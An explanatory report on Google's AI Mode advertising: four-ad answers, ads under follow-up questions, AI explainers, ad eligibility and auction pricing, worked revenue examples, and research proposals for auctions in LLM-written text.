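# Ads in Google's AI Mode: up to four per answer, and the push for Personal Intelligence

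## What AI Mode is and how ads came to it

AI Mode is Google's conversational search. A person asks a question, gets an answer in full sentences, and can ask a follow-up. On November 4, 2026, the search-industry journalist Barry Schwartz reported up to four ads under a single AI Mode answer in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (2026). Two days later, in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence* (2026), he reported pop-ups urging users to turn on Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature that lets Search draw on their email, photos and other Google data.

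Both reports started from screenshots posted by one person, Sachin Patel of the trade site Search Engine Watch. Much of the public record on AI Mode ads comes from short Google posts and screenshots like these. Google announces a test or a launch, usually without saying how many people will see the ads, and people who work in search marketing then publish what they see on their own screens.

### How AI Mode produces an answer

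AI Mode has its own tab in Google Search, next to Images, Videos and Shopping, as Luis Rijo notes in *Explaining AI Mode* (2026) on the online advertising news site PPC Land. People can also open it from the Google app's home screen. They can type or speak a question, or upload a picture or a PDF.

According to Google's help page, AI Mode divides the question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once across several data sources, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then turns the results into one response with links to web pages. One of Google's examples is how to build a website for a small business with limited resources. Someone using ordinary search might look up website builders, then prices, then design advice, and read a few pages on each. AI Mode instead returns a step-by-step guide, from choosing a product to testing and launching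 the site.

An "Ask anything" box stays near the bottom of the screen for follow-up questions in the same conversation. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks about laptops and then asks for only those under $1,000. When Google's systems have too little confidence in the quality of a response, AI Mode shows a set of web links instead of a written answer. Google warns that the answers can misinterpret a web page or miss context, and advises people to check anything important in more than one place.

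Ordinary search takes the query as the user typed it and returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read, with ads above or among them. Ads fit easily into the list because paid and unpaid links look roughly the same. A written answer has no obvious place for an ad, so Google has to put it below the text or somewhere inside it.

AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's ordinary results page, fall between ordinary search and AI Mode. Google adds them automatically when its systems determine that a summary would help, generally on questions with no single right answer, according to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*. The ranked links remain below. On a phone, the user can select "Show more" under an AI Overview to continue into a conversation in AI Mode, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google put ads into AI Overviews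 before AI Mode, and the countries where it runs ads in each still differ slightly.

Google released AI Mode in March 2025, and by October 7 of that year it was available in more than 200 countries and territories, according to PPC Land's *Google expands AI Mode to over 40 countries and territories*. In May 2026, Google announced at its annual developer conference that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users worldwide and that queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, as MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reported. Doubling every quarter means at least a sixteenfold rise in a year. The user figure is harder to interpret because it includes people who tried AI Mode only once in the month as well as people who use it every day.

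According to Google's figures from October 2026, AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional searches, and one AI Mode search in five worldwide includes voice, an image or a document. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave investors the second figure, according to Сизов (2026), in *Google розширює пошукову рекламу зі штучним інтелектом по всьому світу*, a Ukrainian news report. Longer questions are useful to an advertising business. A search for "laptop" could come from a student with an essay due or from a shopper, while a sentence giving a budget, a screen size and a purpose makes it much clearer what the person wants.

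### How search advertising works

To advertise in Google's results, a business sets up a campaign. It supplies the ad, indicates which searches it wants to reach, and bids, either by telling Google what it is willing to pay or by letting Google's software set the amount based on a goal. Traditionally, businesses chose searches by listing keywords, such as "website builder" or "cheap web hosting".

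When someone types a query that suggests an interest in buying, Google runs an ad auction, an automatic contest among advertisers whose campaigns fit the query. In a fraction of a second, the auction decides which ads appear, in what order and at what price. A high bid helps, but Google also weighs how relevant and useful the ad is likely to be. Each winner gets an ad slot, a position for one advertiser's ad, and Google marks the ads "Sponsored" to distinguish them from unpaid results.

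In the standard arrangement the advertiser pays nothing for being seen. It pays when a user clicks, and the price of that click is the cost per click. Suppose that 1,000 people search for a website builder, that they click on ads 40 times between them, and that each click costs the advertiser $3. Google earns $120, or 12 cents per search. In general,

revenue per query = paid clicks per query × cost per click.

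The formula implies that the number of ads under an answer is a poor guide to how much Google earns from it. In this example, a fourth ad adds $30 if prices hold and it draws ten clicks from people who would otherwise have clicked on nothing. If it takes those ten clicks from the three ads above it, Google earns no more than before.

When Google (2025) announced its first tests of ads in AI Mode, it made ads from several existing types of campaign eligible rather than building a separate market. These included Performance Max, in which Google uses its models to choose where a company's ads run across its services, and Search campaigns that let Google match ads to queries beyond the exact keywords listed. A company's ads could therefore appear in AI Mode without the company making a new decision to advertise there.

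### From a test in one country to ads in eleven

Google tried ads in AI-written text before AI Mode existed. It launched them in AI Overviews for US mobile users on October 3, 2024, according to Rijo (2026) in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*.

Google planned to put ads in AI Mode almost from its public start. The Media Leader's *Google expands ads on AI Overviews* recorded that Google launched AI Mode across the US after about two and a half months of consumer testing, in the same week of May 2025 that it announced the ad tests. The May 21 ad announcement already included placement inside the answer, which drew complaints a year later. Google wrote that ads might appear "below and integrated into AI Mode responses" where relevant. In its small-business example, a person who asked how to build a website might see an ad for a website builder as a possible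 next step.

Six months later, on November 21, 2025, Brodie Clark, a consultant who advises companies on search rankings, posted screenshots of ads at the bottom of an AI Mode answer and said it was the first time Google had shown them. But a Google spokesperson told Engadget that the ads were part of tests that had been running for several months, and that Google had no plans at that point to show them to more users. In *Google is testing ads in AI Mode* (2025), Engadget also wrote that the ads looked much like the other links in the answer apart from the "Sponsored" label, and that it found no way to hide them, though ordinary search lets users hide sponsored results after scrolling past them. If Google's account is right, the ads ran for months before the first public sighting, so other features that observers report as new may also be older.

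Google's reluctance to expand ended in January 2026, when it began a pilot called Direct Offers, which lets brands such as Chewy and Gap show deals to shoppers. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), published on May 20, announced tests of two more formats for AI Mode, one of which places a paid entry within a list of recommendations. Within days, MediaPost reported that Juozas Kaziukenas, a New York entrepreneur, had asked AI Mode to recommend a coffeemaker and found a sponsored product in the middle of the list.

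By July, ads were common on at least some kinds of search. An analysis reported by Southern (2026) in *Google AI Mode Shows Ads On 1 In 3 Commercial Keywords* found text ads on nearly a third of the commercial search terms it covered (terms that suggest an interest in buying something). The share for all AI Mode questions must be lower, since many of them have nothing to do with shopping.

Until then, Google had confined AI Mode ads to the United States. The country has fewer than 350 million people, so most of AI Mode's billion monthly users saw no ads. On October 28, 2026, Google announced that it was extending the ads to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were among the places to follow in the fourth quarter. For the US, Google announced multi-turn ads, which appear under answers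 to follow-up questions. Schwartz (2026) added in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries & Multiturn Ads* that Google had recently launched ads in AI Mode in connection with Personal Intelligence.

The announcement came on the day that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that its search revenue growth had slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter. It was also much more public than some earlier steps. Rijo points out that Google extended ads in AI Overviews to 11 more countries in December 2025 by updating a help page. The ten new AI Mode countries are those 11 without Indonesia. Google seems to be introducing AI Mode ads first in countries where it has already run ads next to AI-written text.

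The eleven countries are a small part of the more than 200 countries and territories that have AI Mode, but they include the US and India, which Google has named among its biggest markets. Language may partly explain the selection. As of mid-2026, Google ran ads inside AI Overviews only in English, which is widely used in all ten of the new AI Mode countries. Brazil and Mexico would be a different kind of test, because most people there search in Portuguese or Spanish. None of the fourteen countries Google has named so far is in the European Union, although AI Mode is available in Germany, Italy and many other member states.

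The speed of these changes has varied widely. Half a year separated the first ad tests from the first public screenshots, but multi-turn ads took nine days. *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Schwartz saw them in the US on November 6. The next group of countries may take longer. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no reports of AI Mode ads launching in the UK or Brazil, and it is unclear whether they have started in Mexico. Google's deadline for all three is December 31.

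## What the four-ad answers look like

### An answer about "AI SEO"

Patel's screenshot shows an AI Mode answer about "AI SEO", the practice of getting a brand mentioned in AI-written answers. The name comes from search engine optimization, the older practice of getting web pages to rank high in search results. Neither Patel nor Schwartz gave the exact question, but *Google AI Mode gains a fourth ad slot below some answers* (Rijo, 2026) describes the screen in detail.

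A thin line separates the answer from a block labeled "Sponsored". The block opens with a sentence in the same tone as the answer. It begins "To get started with AI SEO, you can explore services" and mentions the kinds of help on offer, such as audits. Below it are four stacked text ads, each consisting mainly of a headline and a short description. Several other AI Mode layouts include shopping ads, which show a product picture, a price and the seller's name.

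The top ad is from eintelligenceweb, an agency that offers to handle a company's whole AI SEO strategy, starting with a free audit. HubSpot comes second, with a 28-day free trial of a tool it contrasts with rival products that only produce a score. Yext offers a free scan of how visible a business is in AI answers, and Siteimprove promises AI insights into content and rankings. Each ad has a logo, the advertiser's name and a three-dot menu, and two also have a small image. None shows a web address, so a reader who doesn't know the company has little information about it before clicking.

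In July 2026, Google announced a new section called "How this ad was made" in the panel that opens from the three-dot menu on its ads. The section is meant to help people understand when someone used generative AI to create or alter an ad (Sharma, 2026, *Expanding AI transparency in ads*).

The "Ask anything" box is directly under the fourth ad. The unpaid sources are in a separate panel to the right of the answer. The first three are a page from SEO.ai, a Salesforce guide to AI for SEO, and Google's own guidance for website developers. The SEO.ai page is a sales page for an AI SEO service, so a reader of this answer sees five companies selling similar help, four of them through paid ads.

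### What one screenshot can establish

The screenshot is good evidence that AI Mode can put four ads under one answer, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Patel published it, Schwartz reproduced it, and Rijo described it, so the three reports amount to one observation. According to Rijo, neither Patel nor Schwartz indicates how many users see four ads, in which countries, or on what kinds of question. Neither report includes a comment from Google, and Google does not appear to have commented since.

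It is also unclear whether four-ad answers were new. Schwartz wasn't sure, and his usual number, "one or two ads, sometimes three", is an experienced observer's impression, not a count. Google had said on its earnings call the week before that it would show more ads in AI Mode, so an increase in early November would make sense. But four-ad answers could have gone unreported for a while, as the first AI Mode ads did.

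The answer's topic, AI SEO, is another reason for caution. Search marketing companies tend to be good at buying search ads, and a question about their trade probably attracts more bidders than most. People who work in search marketing are also more likely than other users to ask such questions and post the results. Most answers could still have one ad or none, even if an answer about AI SEO has four.

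Schwartz's doubt came partly from ordinary search, where Google has officially shown up to four text ads since 2016. When Google gathered these ads under a single "Sponsored results" label, it wrote that "you'll still never see more than four text ads in a grouping". The limit applies to each group, and ordinary search can have one group near the top of the page and another at the bottom, so a page can contain more than four text ads.

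The block in Patel's screenshot has four ads, as many as the largest group of text ads in ordinary search. Google may have carried that limit over to AI Mode, though it does not seem to have published a limit for AI Mode answers. If the same limit applies, a fifth text ad in the same block would be unlikely.

In ordinary search, a group of four ads at the top of the page pushes the unpaid results down. Google designed the group's label to stay at the top of the screen as people scroll through the ads. In AI Mode, the four ads in the screenshot come after the answer, when the reader may already have what they wanted.

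### AI explainers

As Rijo points out, no advertiser wrote the sentence above the four ads. Google calls the text that its AI writes around an ad an "AI explainer". According to Rijo's account of Google's help pages, advertisers cannot write, edit or approve these explainers, or opt out of them. They can still supply headlines, descriptions and images for their own ads.

Google announced explainers in May 2026 as part of two new ad formats for AI Mode. The company says Gemini evaluates and summarizes information about a product or service, and the ad displays the result beside the advertiser's own material. Monkman, one of the Google product leaders quoted by PPC Land, said the system fetches search results about the advertiser and summarizes them, much as AI Mode does for an ordinary answer.

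Monkman said advertisers cannot directly influence the explainer. They may be able to influence it indirectly, because better coverage of a company in search results gives Gemini better material to summarize. The four companies in Patel's screenshot sell help with roughly this.

Google calls the explainer "independent". It is independent of the advertiser, but Google writes it and usually earns money when the reader clicks. According to Monkman, Google's user research found that explainers increase people's trust in the product and make them more likely to consider the ads. That would give Google a commercial reason to use explainers widely even if they were no more accurate than the advertisers' own claims.

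It is unclear whether the sentence in Patel's screenshot is an AI explainer. It is in the sponsored block and introduces all four ads in Google's words, and the help pages describe explainers loosely enough to include it. But neither Patel nor Schwartz identified it as one, and it does little of what Google said explainers would do. It names none of the four companies and gives no reason to choose one over another. It could be a generic heading, since other AI Mode ad blocks have had similar lines above them.

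### How ads moved into the answer

After the 2025 tests, which put ads at the bottom of the page, Google began to place some inside the answer.

One of the formats Google announced on May 20, 2026, the "Highlighted Answer", openly puts a paid entry in a list of recommendations. Google's example was a list of the best language apps for a trip, and the sample image used Duolingo. The sponsored coffeemaker that Kaziukenas found fits this description.

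The other new format, "Conversational Discovery", is an ad that Gemini builds around a particular question. In Google's example, a person wants low-maintenance ways to make a home smell like a spa or a rainy forest. The ad highlights the product features relevant to that request, and the sample image showed a Pura fragrance diffuser. The ad's wording can depend on what the person asked, whereas in ordinary search a company might show the same ad to everyone who looks for a diffuser.

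Google also expanded Direct Offers, a pilot that began in January. Brands can upload discounts, giveaways and local coupons, and Gemini combines them into a deal for a specific search, within limits the brand sets. Google said the deals would now appear in the AI Mode response itself, and that travel companies such as Booking and Expedia would soon be able to place offers inside a person's trip planning.

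Advertisers cannot create any of these three formats directly. Google generates them from information that advertisers submit and chooses the text and images, according to the trade publication Practical Ecommerce. Companies are more likely to appear in them if they use Performance Max or AI Max, a Google product that lets its models match ads to searches beyond a keyword list.

The same announcement included two ad formats for Search more broadly. In one, Gemini picks out a retailer's most relevant products when someone searches for something like an espresso machine, and explains why one of them may suit that person. In the other, the ad contains a chat agent that answers questions using the advertiser's website. In Google's example, a student researching universities could ask the agent questions instead of filling in a form.

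Five days after the announcement, Brodie Clark posted a screenshot of AI Mode ads mixed in with unpaid results and called it Google's biggest step so far in making money from AI Mode. Clark wrote that ads had previously appeared only at the end of a response. Search Engine Roundtable, the news site that Schwartz runs, was less sure that this was new, because Google already mixes ads with unpaid results in ordinary search. The site also published a screenshot from Patel of a plainer shopping unit, whose cards showed only a store name, a logo and a price. On June 28, an account that tracks changes to Google's results reported the mixed format on desktop for the first time.

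Then, in late August, Clark found a shopping carousel, which is a row of product cards, inside an AI Mode response, with another ad unit at the bottom. He said the carousel had not appeared inside a response before. He later found a single shopping ad inside an answer, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit*.

A test in September made ads harder to distinguish from the answer. Patel found ads that looked like normal AI Mode text, with links in the running sentences, under a "Sponsored" label. In *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, Schwartz (2026) tried a similar query and saw ads in the usual format, in a separate section below the answer. People asking nearly the same thing can evidently see quite different layouts, so it is risky to generalize from one screenshot.

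Schwartz thought the text ads looked too much like unpaid content, but doubted they would get as many clicks as the normal format. He argued that people tend not to click on links in AI answers, so an ad there needs to stand out. If he is right, Google has a commercial reason to avoid the format that looks least like an ad.

### Ads under follow-up questions

Ads can also accumulate over a multi-turn conversation. In Schwartz's November 6 test, the opening question was which foldable phone to get. AI Mode named five phones, compared them in a table and ended with questions, including whether the user had an iPhone or an Android phone.

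A "Sponsored" block below the answer contained the line "You might consider these related products" and four shopping ads. Three were for versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold8, sold by Samsung itself at prices from $1,599.99 to $2,199.99, according to Rijo's description of the test.

In the follow-up, the user said they loved iPhones and asked whether the Duo, Apple's foldable phone, needed a case. AI Mode strongly recommended one. It listed two Apple products, at $79 and $129, and named two other makers of rugged cases. A second sponsored block followed with four more ads. The first was for a $45.99 case from Vyrloom, which AI Mode had not suggested.

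The ads became more specific as the conversation went on. After the first question, Google could only tell that the user wanted a foldable phone. After the second, it knew which phone and which accessory, partly because AI Mode had asked what the person was using. Questions like this can make the next ads more valuable, because an advertiser selling iPhone Duo cases would rather reach someone who has just asked about one. But a good shop assistant would ask the same thing, and there is no evidence that Google designs these questions to sell ads.

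According to the Google help page quoted in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026), ads can appear within or alongside AI answers when "a search or conversation has commercial relevance". The word "conversation" suggests that Google may consider earlier questions as well as the latest one. Personal Intelligence probably did not affect the ads in Schwartz's test, because the screenshot shows a "Sign in" button, which indicates that the session was not connected to a Google account.

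The evidence for multi-turn ads is firmer than the evidence for a new fourth ad, because Google announced them and Schwartz then found them. It is less certain how far into a conversation they continue, because the screenshot covers only the first two questions. The only evidence for later questions is one sentence in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026), which mentions further ads "in the third and fourth follow-up queries". On November 19, the aggregator PPC News Feed described the ads as "fully operational in the U.S.", but it was repeating Schwartz's report without adding a test of its own.

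### Golf shoes and the two meanings of "four"

On November 12, the SEO consultant Glenn Gabe posted two screenshots of an AI Mode conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. According to *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a waterproof shoe with replaceable spikes, then asked about sizing, width and preferred spike type. A "Sponsored" block appeared directly below these questions.

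Its heading read "options available from local retailers". The four shopping ads below it were from DICK'S Sporting Goods, Golf Galaxy, Golf Headquarters and Worldwide Golf Shops, and each showed a sale price next to a higher original price. Only the first two gave a location, each a town in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The other two shops may also have been nearby, but their ads didn't show this. If Google's AI wrote the heading, it may have applied to all four ads a description that fitted two of them.

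In Gabe's second screenshot, each source card for the answer had Google's name and logo and came from the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products. The sources in the AI SEO example had included pages from other companies' websites. Clicking on a card opened a product panel with more ads under the heading "Sponsored Stores".

Observers first saw Sponsored Stores in March, so at least part of this layout predates November. Rijo cautions that the screenshots fit the direction Google had announced but do not prove that Google added these ads in response to its quarterly results.

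Rijo also reported that a second analyst had counted four ad placements in a single response. A placement is a part of the screen where Google puts ads, and it can hold several. The four ads in Patel's screenshot shared one placement, with one label and one introductory sentence. Clark's August example had two placements, one inside the answer and one at the bottom. Gabe's screenshots also showed two, if the product panel counts as part of the answer even though its ads appear only after a click.

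The November 4 and November 12 reports therefore cannot be treated as measurements of the same thing. A response with four placements could contain four ads or many more, depending on how many ads each placement holds. The arrangement also matters because readers can avoid a single block of ads at the end by stopping when the answer does, but they have to read past ads between paragraphs.

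## How ads are chosen and priced in AI Mode

Google fills the ad slots in AI Mode from the same campaigns that supply ordinary search. It has published which campaigns can appear there but has said less about how it matches ads to a conversation. Its help pages on ranking and pricing describe ordinary search without mentioning AI Mode, so outsiders have to infer how those last steps work there. Google often uses pool vacuum cleaners as its example when it explains ads in AI answers, so an ad for one can illustrate most of the process.

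### Which campaigns can appear

When Google announced its first tests of ads in AI Mode in May 2025, advertisers could reach AI Mode through Performance Max campaigns, Shopping campaigns (which turn a retailer's product list into ads), or Search campaigns that used broad match.

Broad match is the loosest of three settings that control how closely a search must fit an advertiser's keyword. With exact match, the search should mean the same as the keyword. With phrase match, it should include that meaning, and with broad match it only has to be related. Google explained that AI Overviews tend to answer complex questions, which advertisers are less likely to target with keywords. A pool vacuum company might bid on "pool vacuum cleaners", but probably not on "why is my pool green and how do I clean it".

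AI Max loosens the matching further. It treats exact and phrase match keywords as broad match, and can match ads to searches without any keyword, Search Engine Land reported. According to Google, it also customizes an ad's headlines and descriptions, and can send people to a page on the advertiser's site that better fits their search. Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, said that broad match was enough to reach AI answers, though many advertisers had assumed they would need AI Max.

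Companies that used only exact and phrase match had no ads in AI Mode, and some preferred it that way. PPC Land's *Exact and phrase match keywords gain AI Mode ads in Google test* (2026) describes these settings as advertisers' main way of keeping their budgets out of AI answers. On September 3, 2026, Anthony Higman, who runs ADSQUIRE, posted that Google was showing ads from such campaigns in AI Mode. Marvin confirmed it the next day, but called it "a small experiment" limited to searches with "explicit and direct user intent". Higman thought it was a big deal because it changed the rule on whose ads could appear.

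Within two months the experiment became the general rule. On October 28, the day it announced ads in ten more countries, Google updated a help page to list exact and phrase match keywords as eligible when a search "expresses direct commercial intent". Google confirmed to Schwartz that the change was live (*Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, 2026). Google's announcement linked to the help page without mentioning the new rule, and Schwartz noticed the change only in December, after an advertiser posted about it.

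Google gives the search "pool vacuum cleaners" as an example of direct commercial intent. An advertiser can now reach that search in AI Mode with an exact match keyword, but still needs one of the broader options to appear under the question about the green pool. Google does not seem to have published a rule for classifying searches in between, such as "is a robot better than a hose for cleaning a pool".

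Google also credits exact match keywords with ad views from searches that don't match them. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce analyzed 383 million ad views from online retailers' campaigns in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the first half of 2025, nearly all the views credited to exact match keywords came from searches that actually matched. By July 2026, the share was about 71%, according to PPC Land. A company that lists only exact match keywords may therefore have its ads appear in AI Mode for searches it didn't choose.

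The automated products keep their advantage with Google's newest formats, and Google has been moving advertisers toward AI Max. In September 2026 it began converting campaigns that used certain older automation settings to AI Max. Google says AI Max brings advertisers more sales and other useful actions. But when Smarter Ecommerce studied more than 250 retail campaigns in 2025, return on ad spending was about 35% lower with AI Max than with the traditional match types. The study covered AI Max as a whole, so it doesn't show whether ads in AI Mode performed differently from the rest.

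### How Google matches ads to an answer

Eligibility only makes the pool vacuum company's ad a candidate. Google then has to decide whether a question warrants ads and which ones fit.

An ad in an AI Overview must fit both the question and the answer that Google's AI has written. The person with the green pool hasn't asked to buy anything, but the answer may suggest testing the water, removing debris and vacuuming. Google can then infer that the person might want a pool vacuum.

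Google described this method for AI Overviews before it expanded the help page to cover AI Mode. Under the new version of the page, advertisers can't use exact and phrase match keywords for "contextual matching on broader exploratory questions". This seems to be the same technique, so AI Mode probably uses it too. Google has not explained whether an ad inside an AI Mode answer must meet a stricter test than one below the answer.

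If AI Mode does match ads to its answers, the wording of an answer partly determines which companies compete. An answer that recommends vacuuming favors sellers of vacuums, and one that recommends chemical treatment favors sellers of chlorine. Advertisers bid without seeing the answer. Google describes a process in which the answer influences the ads, and there is no evidence that it changes answers to suit the available ads.

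It is less clear whether earlier questions in a conversation affect which ads appear. Schwartz's test with foldable phones doesn't settle this, because the second question named the phone and asked about a case. A follow-up such as "which is the cheapest?" would be a better test, because its meaning depends on the question before it.

As of July 2026, Google did not show ads inside AI Overviews on sensitive subjects such as alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics. Ads above and below the overview follow the rules of ordinary search.

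### How Google ranks the ads

In ordinary search, Google gives each candidate ad a score called Ad Rank. According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, Google calculates the score once to decide whether an ad may appear and again to decide its position. The score depends partly on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the page it leads to, how much Google expects extras such as a phone number or additional links to affect the ad's performance, and how close the competition is.

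Google also considers the search terms, the person's location and device, the time, and the other ads and results on the page. It also uses "other user signals and attributes", a phrase broad enough to cover some personal data.

An ad must then clear a minimum score, which Google calls an Ad Rank threshold. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the company sets these minimums separately for each auction. They are higher for low-quality ads and positions near the top of the page, and they vary with the subject of the search and the user's location and device.

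Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers and up to four ad positions above the search results. The advertisers' scores are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and the minimum to appear above the results is 40, so only two ads appear there. The ads with scores of 30 and 10 appear below the results, where the minimum is 8, and the ad with a score of 5 does not appear.

The number of ads on a page can therefore change even if the layout does not. If AI Mode works the same way, the four ads under the "AI SEO" answer might reflect a new fourth slot, a lower threshold, or four strong bidders, and a screenshot cannot show which. Google's reports group ads in AI Mode with top-of-page ads, but Google has not said whether both face the same thresholds.

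Google also runs a separate auction for each ad location on the results page. An advertiser's ads can show only once in each location, but they can show in more than one location. If this carries over to AI Mode, a company could appear both inside an answer and in the block at the end. Shopping ads seem to follow a different rule, since Samsung had three of the four ads in one block during Schwartz's phone test.

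Google has confirmed that ads above and below the text of AI Overviews go through its existing ranking system, and that ads inside the text must also win an auction. It does not seem to have said this as plainly about AI Mode. The simplest assumption is that AI Mode uses the same system with different settings, because the ads come from the same campaigns.

### What an advertiser pays for a click

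In the textbook version of a search auction, each advertiser pays just enough to keep its position. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction. A simple form of it multiplies each bid by a measure of the ad's quality and ranks the ads by the result:

score = bid × quality

price per click = score of the next ad down ÷ own quality.

Suppose the pool vacuum company bids $3 and has a quality of 2, while a rival bids $5 and has a quality of 1. The company's score is 6 and the rival's is 5, so the company gets the higher slot despite its lower bid. Its higher quality also lowers its price, because it needs a bid of only $2.50 to reach the score of 5 that keeps it there. It therefore pays $2.50 a click.

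Google says that in ordinary search, too, an advertiser pays the minimum needed to clear the thresholds and beat the competitor directly below. If no competitor qualifies, the advertiser pays a reserve price based on the threshold, which can still be high.

But Google's formula is more complicated. One of Google's examples includes negative Ad Ranks, which are impossible if the score is only a bid multiplied by a positive quality measure. Google also says that an ad with a large lead over its rival may pay more, in return for "the increased certainty of winning". In the textbook auction, the higher score always wins and the size of the lead doesn't affect the price.

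Google does not appear to have published the exact pricing rule for AI Mode. Even if it uses the same rule as ordinary search, prices could differ because the thresholds and predicted clicks may be different. An ad after a long answer may attract fewer clicks than one at the top of a results page, and an AI explainer may make people more or less likely to click.

In the US government's antitrust case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had adjusted its auction with what it called "pricing knobs" to raise the price of text ads. It raised prices gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal fluctuations, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* (2025). In Google's own surveys, advertisers noticed prices going up but did not realize that Google was responsible.

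The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to report certain changes to its search text ad auction to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. For each change, Google must provide its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. These reports may be of limited use for understanding AI Mode, because they cover text ads, while many AI Mode ads are shopping ads or formats that Gemini builds. Google also doesn't have to report experiments until they lead to a change in the auction, and it has described many of its steps in AI Mode as tests.

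### Why a fourth ad can lower revenue

The textbook rule can be used to work out what a fourth slot might be worth. In this invented example, five advertisers have ads of equal quality and bid $10, $8, $6, $5 and $3 a click. For every 1,000 answers, the first slot gets 60 clicks, the second 40, the third 30 and the fourth, if there is one, 20.

With three slots, the top advertiser pays the second advertiser's bid of $8 a click, the second pays $6 and the third pays $5. Google earns $870. If it adds a fourth slot, the $5 bidder takes it and pays $3 a click, which brings in another $60.

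This assumes that the new ad takes no clicks from the others. If it takes a tenth of each one's clicks, Google earns less than it did with three ads.

| Google's income per 1,000 answers | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three slots | $480 | $240 | $150 | – | $870 |
| Four slots, no clicks taken from other ads | $480 | $240 | $150 | $60 | $930 |
| Four slots, other ads lose a tenth of their clicks | $432 | $216 | $135 | $60 | $843 |

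In the last case, total clicks rise from 130 to 137, but each new click brings in less money than each one lost. The fourth ad increases revenue only if the other ads lose less than about 7% of their clicks. A rise in total clicks is therefore weak evidence that AI Mode is earning more.

Bidders may also change their bids, because under the textbook rule an honest bid is not always the best one. Suppose the five bids are the most each advertiser would pay for a click. The top advertiser values a click at $10 and pays $8, so it gains $2 on each of 60 clicks, or $120. If it bid $7 instead, it would drop to the second slot and pay $6, gaining $4 on each of 40 clicks, or $160.

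The game theory of these auctions goes back to work by Varian and by Edelman and colleagues in the 2000s. A standard prediction is that each advertiser lowers its bid until it would gain as much from its own slot as from the slot above at a price equal to its bid. In the four-slot example, the $5 advertiser gains $2 on each of its 20 clicks, or $40. It would gain more from the third slot's 30 clicks only if they cost less than about $3.67 each, so it bids $3.67. The price of the third slot falls from $5 to $3.67, and the same reasoning lowers the prices above it.

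Without a fourth slot, the $5 advertiser gets nothing if it loses the third, so it bids its full $5. Once all the advertisers have adjusted their bids, Google earns $730 with three slots and $670 with four. The fourth slot takes no clicks from the other ads, but it reduces Google's revenue by $60 because it weakens competition for the third.

This outcome is close to the worst for Google that the theory allows. Many advertisers leave bidding to Google's software, and they may not adjust in this way. Google can also protect its revenue by setting a minimum price. If it charged at least $4 for the fourth slot, four slots would earn $750 after the same adjustments, slightly more than three slots would. The effect of a fourth ad therefore depends on the minimum price and on where the ad's clicks come from, and Google hasn't published either for AI Mode.

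### Why advertisers cannot opt out of AI Mode alone

Businesses in the ten new countries have no separate setting to keep their ads out of AI Mode, Rijo reported. The same is true in the US. Similarly, advertisers cannot opt out of ads inside AI Overviews or choose to appear only there.

Google treats AI Mode as one more place where an existing campaign can run. Until this fall, a company could keep its ads out by using only exact and phrase match keywords. Those keywords are now eligible too, so a company that wants to be sure of avoiding AI Mode may have to give up ads in ordinary search.

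Google doesn't seem to have explained why it offers no switch. The example with five bidders suggests a commercial motive. With three slots, the $5 bidder's ad never appears, but its bid sets the price of the third slot. If that bidder left, the price would fall to $3 and Google's income would drop from $870 to $810, assuming the other bids stayed the same. A new ad market needs many bidders to keep prices up, and automatic entry provides them from the first day.

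The arrangement could also suit advertisers. Google recommends automated bidding, in which its software sets a bid for each auction according to the advertiser's goals. If clicks from AI Mode produced fewer sales, the software could bid less for them, and the advertiser would have little reason to opt out. But the advertiser has to trust Google's software to do this, because Google doesn't provide separate results for AI Mode.

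Microsoft guarantees that exact match keywords take priority over every other type of campaign competing for the same placement, which gives advertisers more control on this point. Google has no equivalent guarantee, according to PPC Land.

### Auctions designed for AI-written text

Ads in a separate block below an answer can be sold through the familiar auction, because they have a first slot, a second slot and so on. Ads written into the answer are harder to sell this way, because an advertiser might want a longer description, a mention in the most relevant paragraph, or more favorable wording. Since 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere have proposed several auctions for these ads, but there is no evidence that Google uses any of them in AI Mode.

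*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey et al., 2024), by Google researchers, is the proposal closest to ordinary search ads. In it, a language model summarizes several ads in one paragraph. An auction first sets each advertiser's payment and level of "prominence", which might mean its share of the words. The model then writes the summary to match those levels. If the predictions of how prominence affects clicks are accurate, the design produces the summary with the greatest total value, and no advertiser can gain by misstating what a click is worth to it.

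These guarantees depend on the model following the auction's allocation. If an advertiser pays for twice the prominence of a rival and the model gives them equal space, the payment no longer matches what the advertiser received. Dubey and colleagues therefore use repeated rounds of reasoning to keep the model to its instructions.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), by Dütting and colleagues, most of them also at Google, describes an earlier design in which the auction produces the text directly, without a separate writing step. Each advertiser has its own language model, which represents the text that the advertiser would like to see. The auction builds a shared text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, blending the models' predictions for each token and giving more weight to higher bidders.

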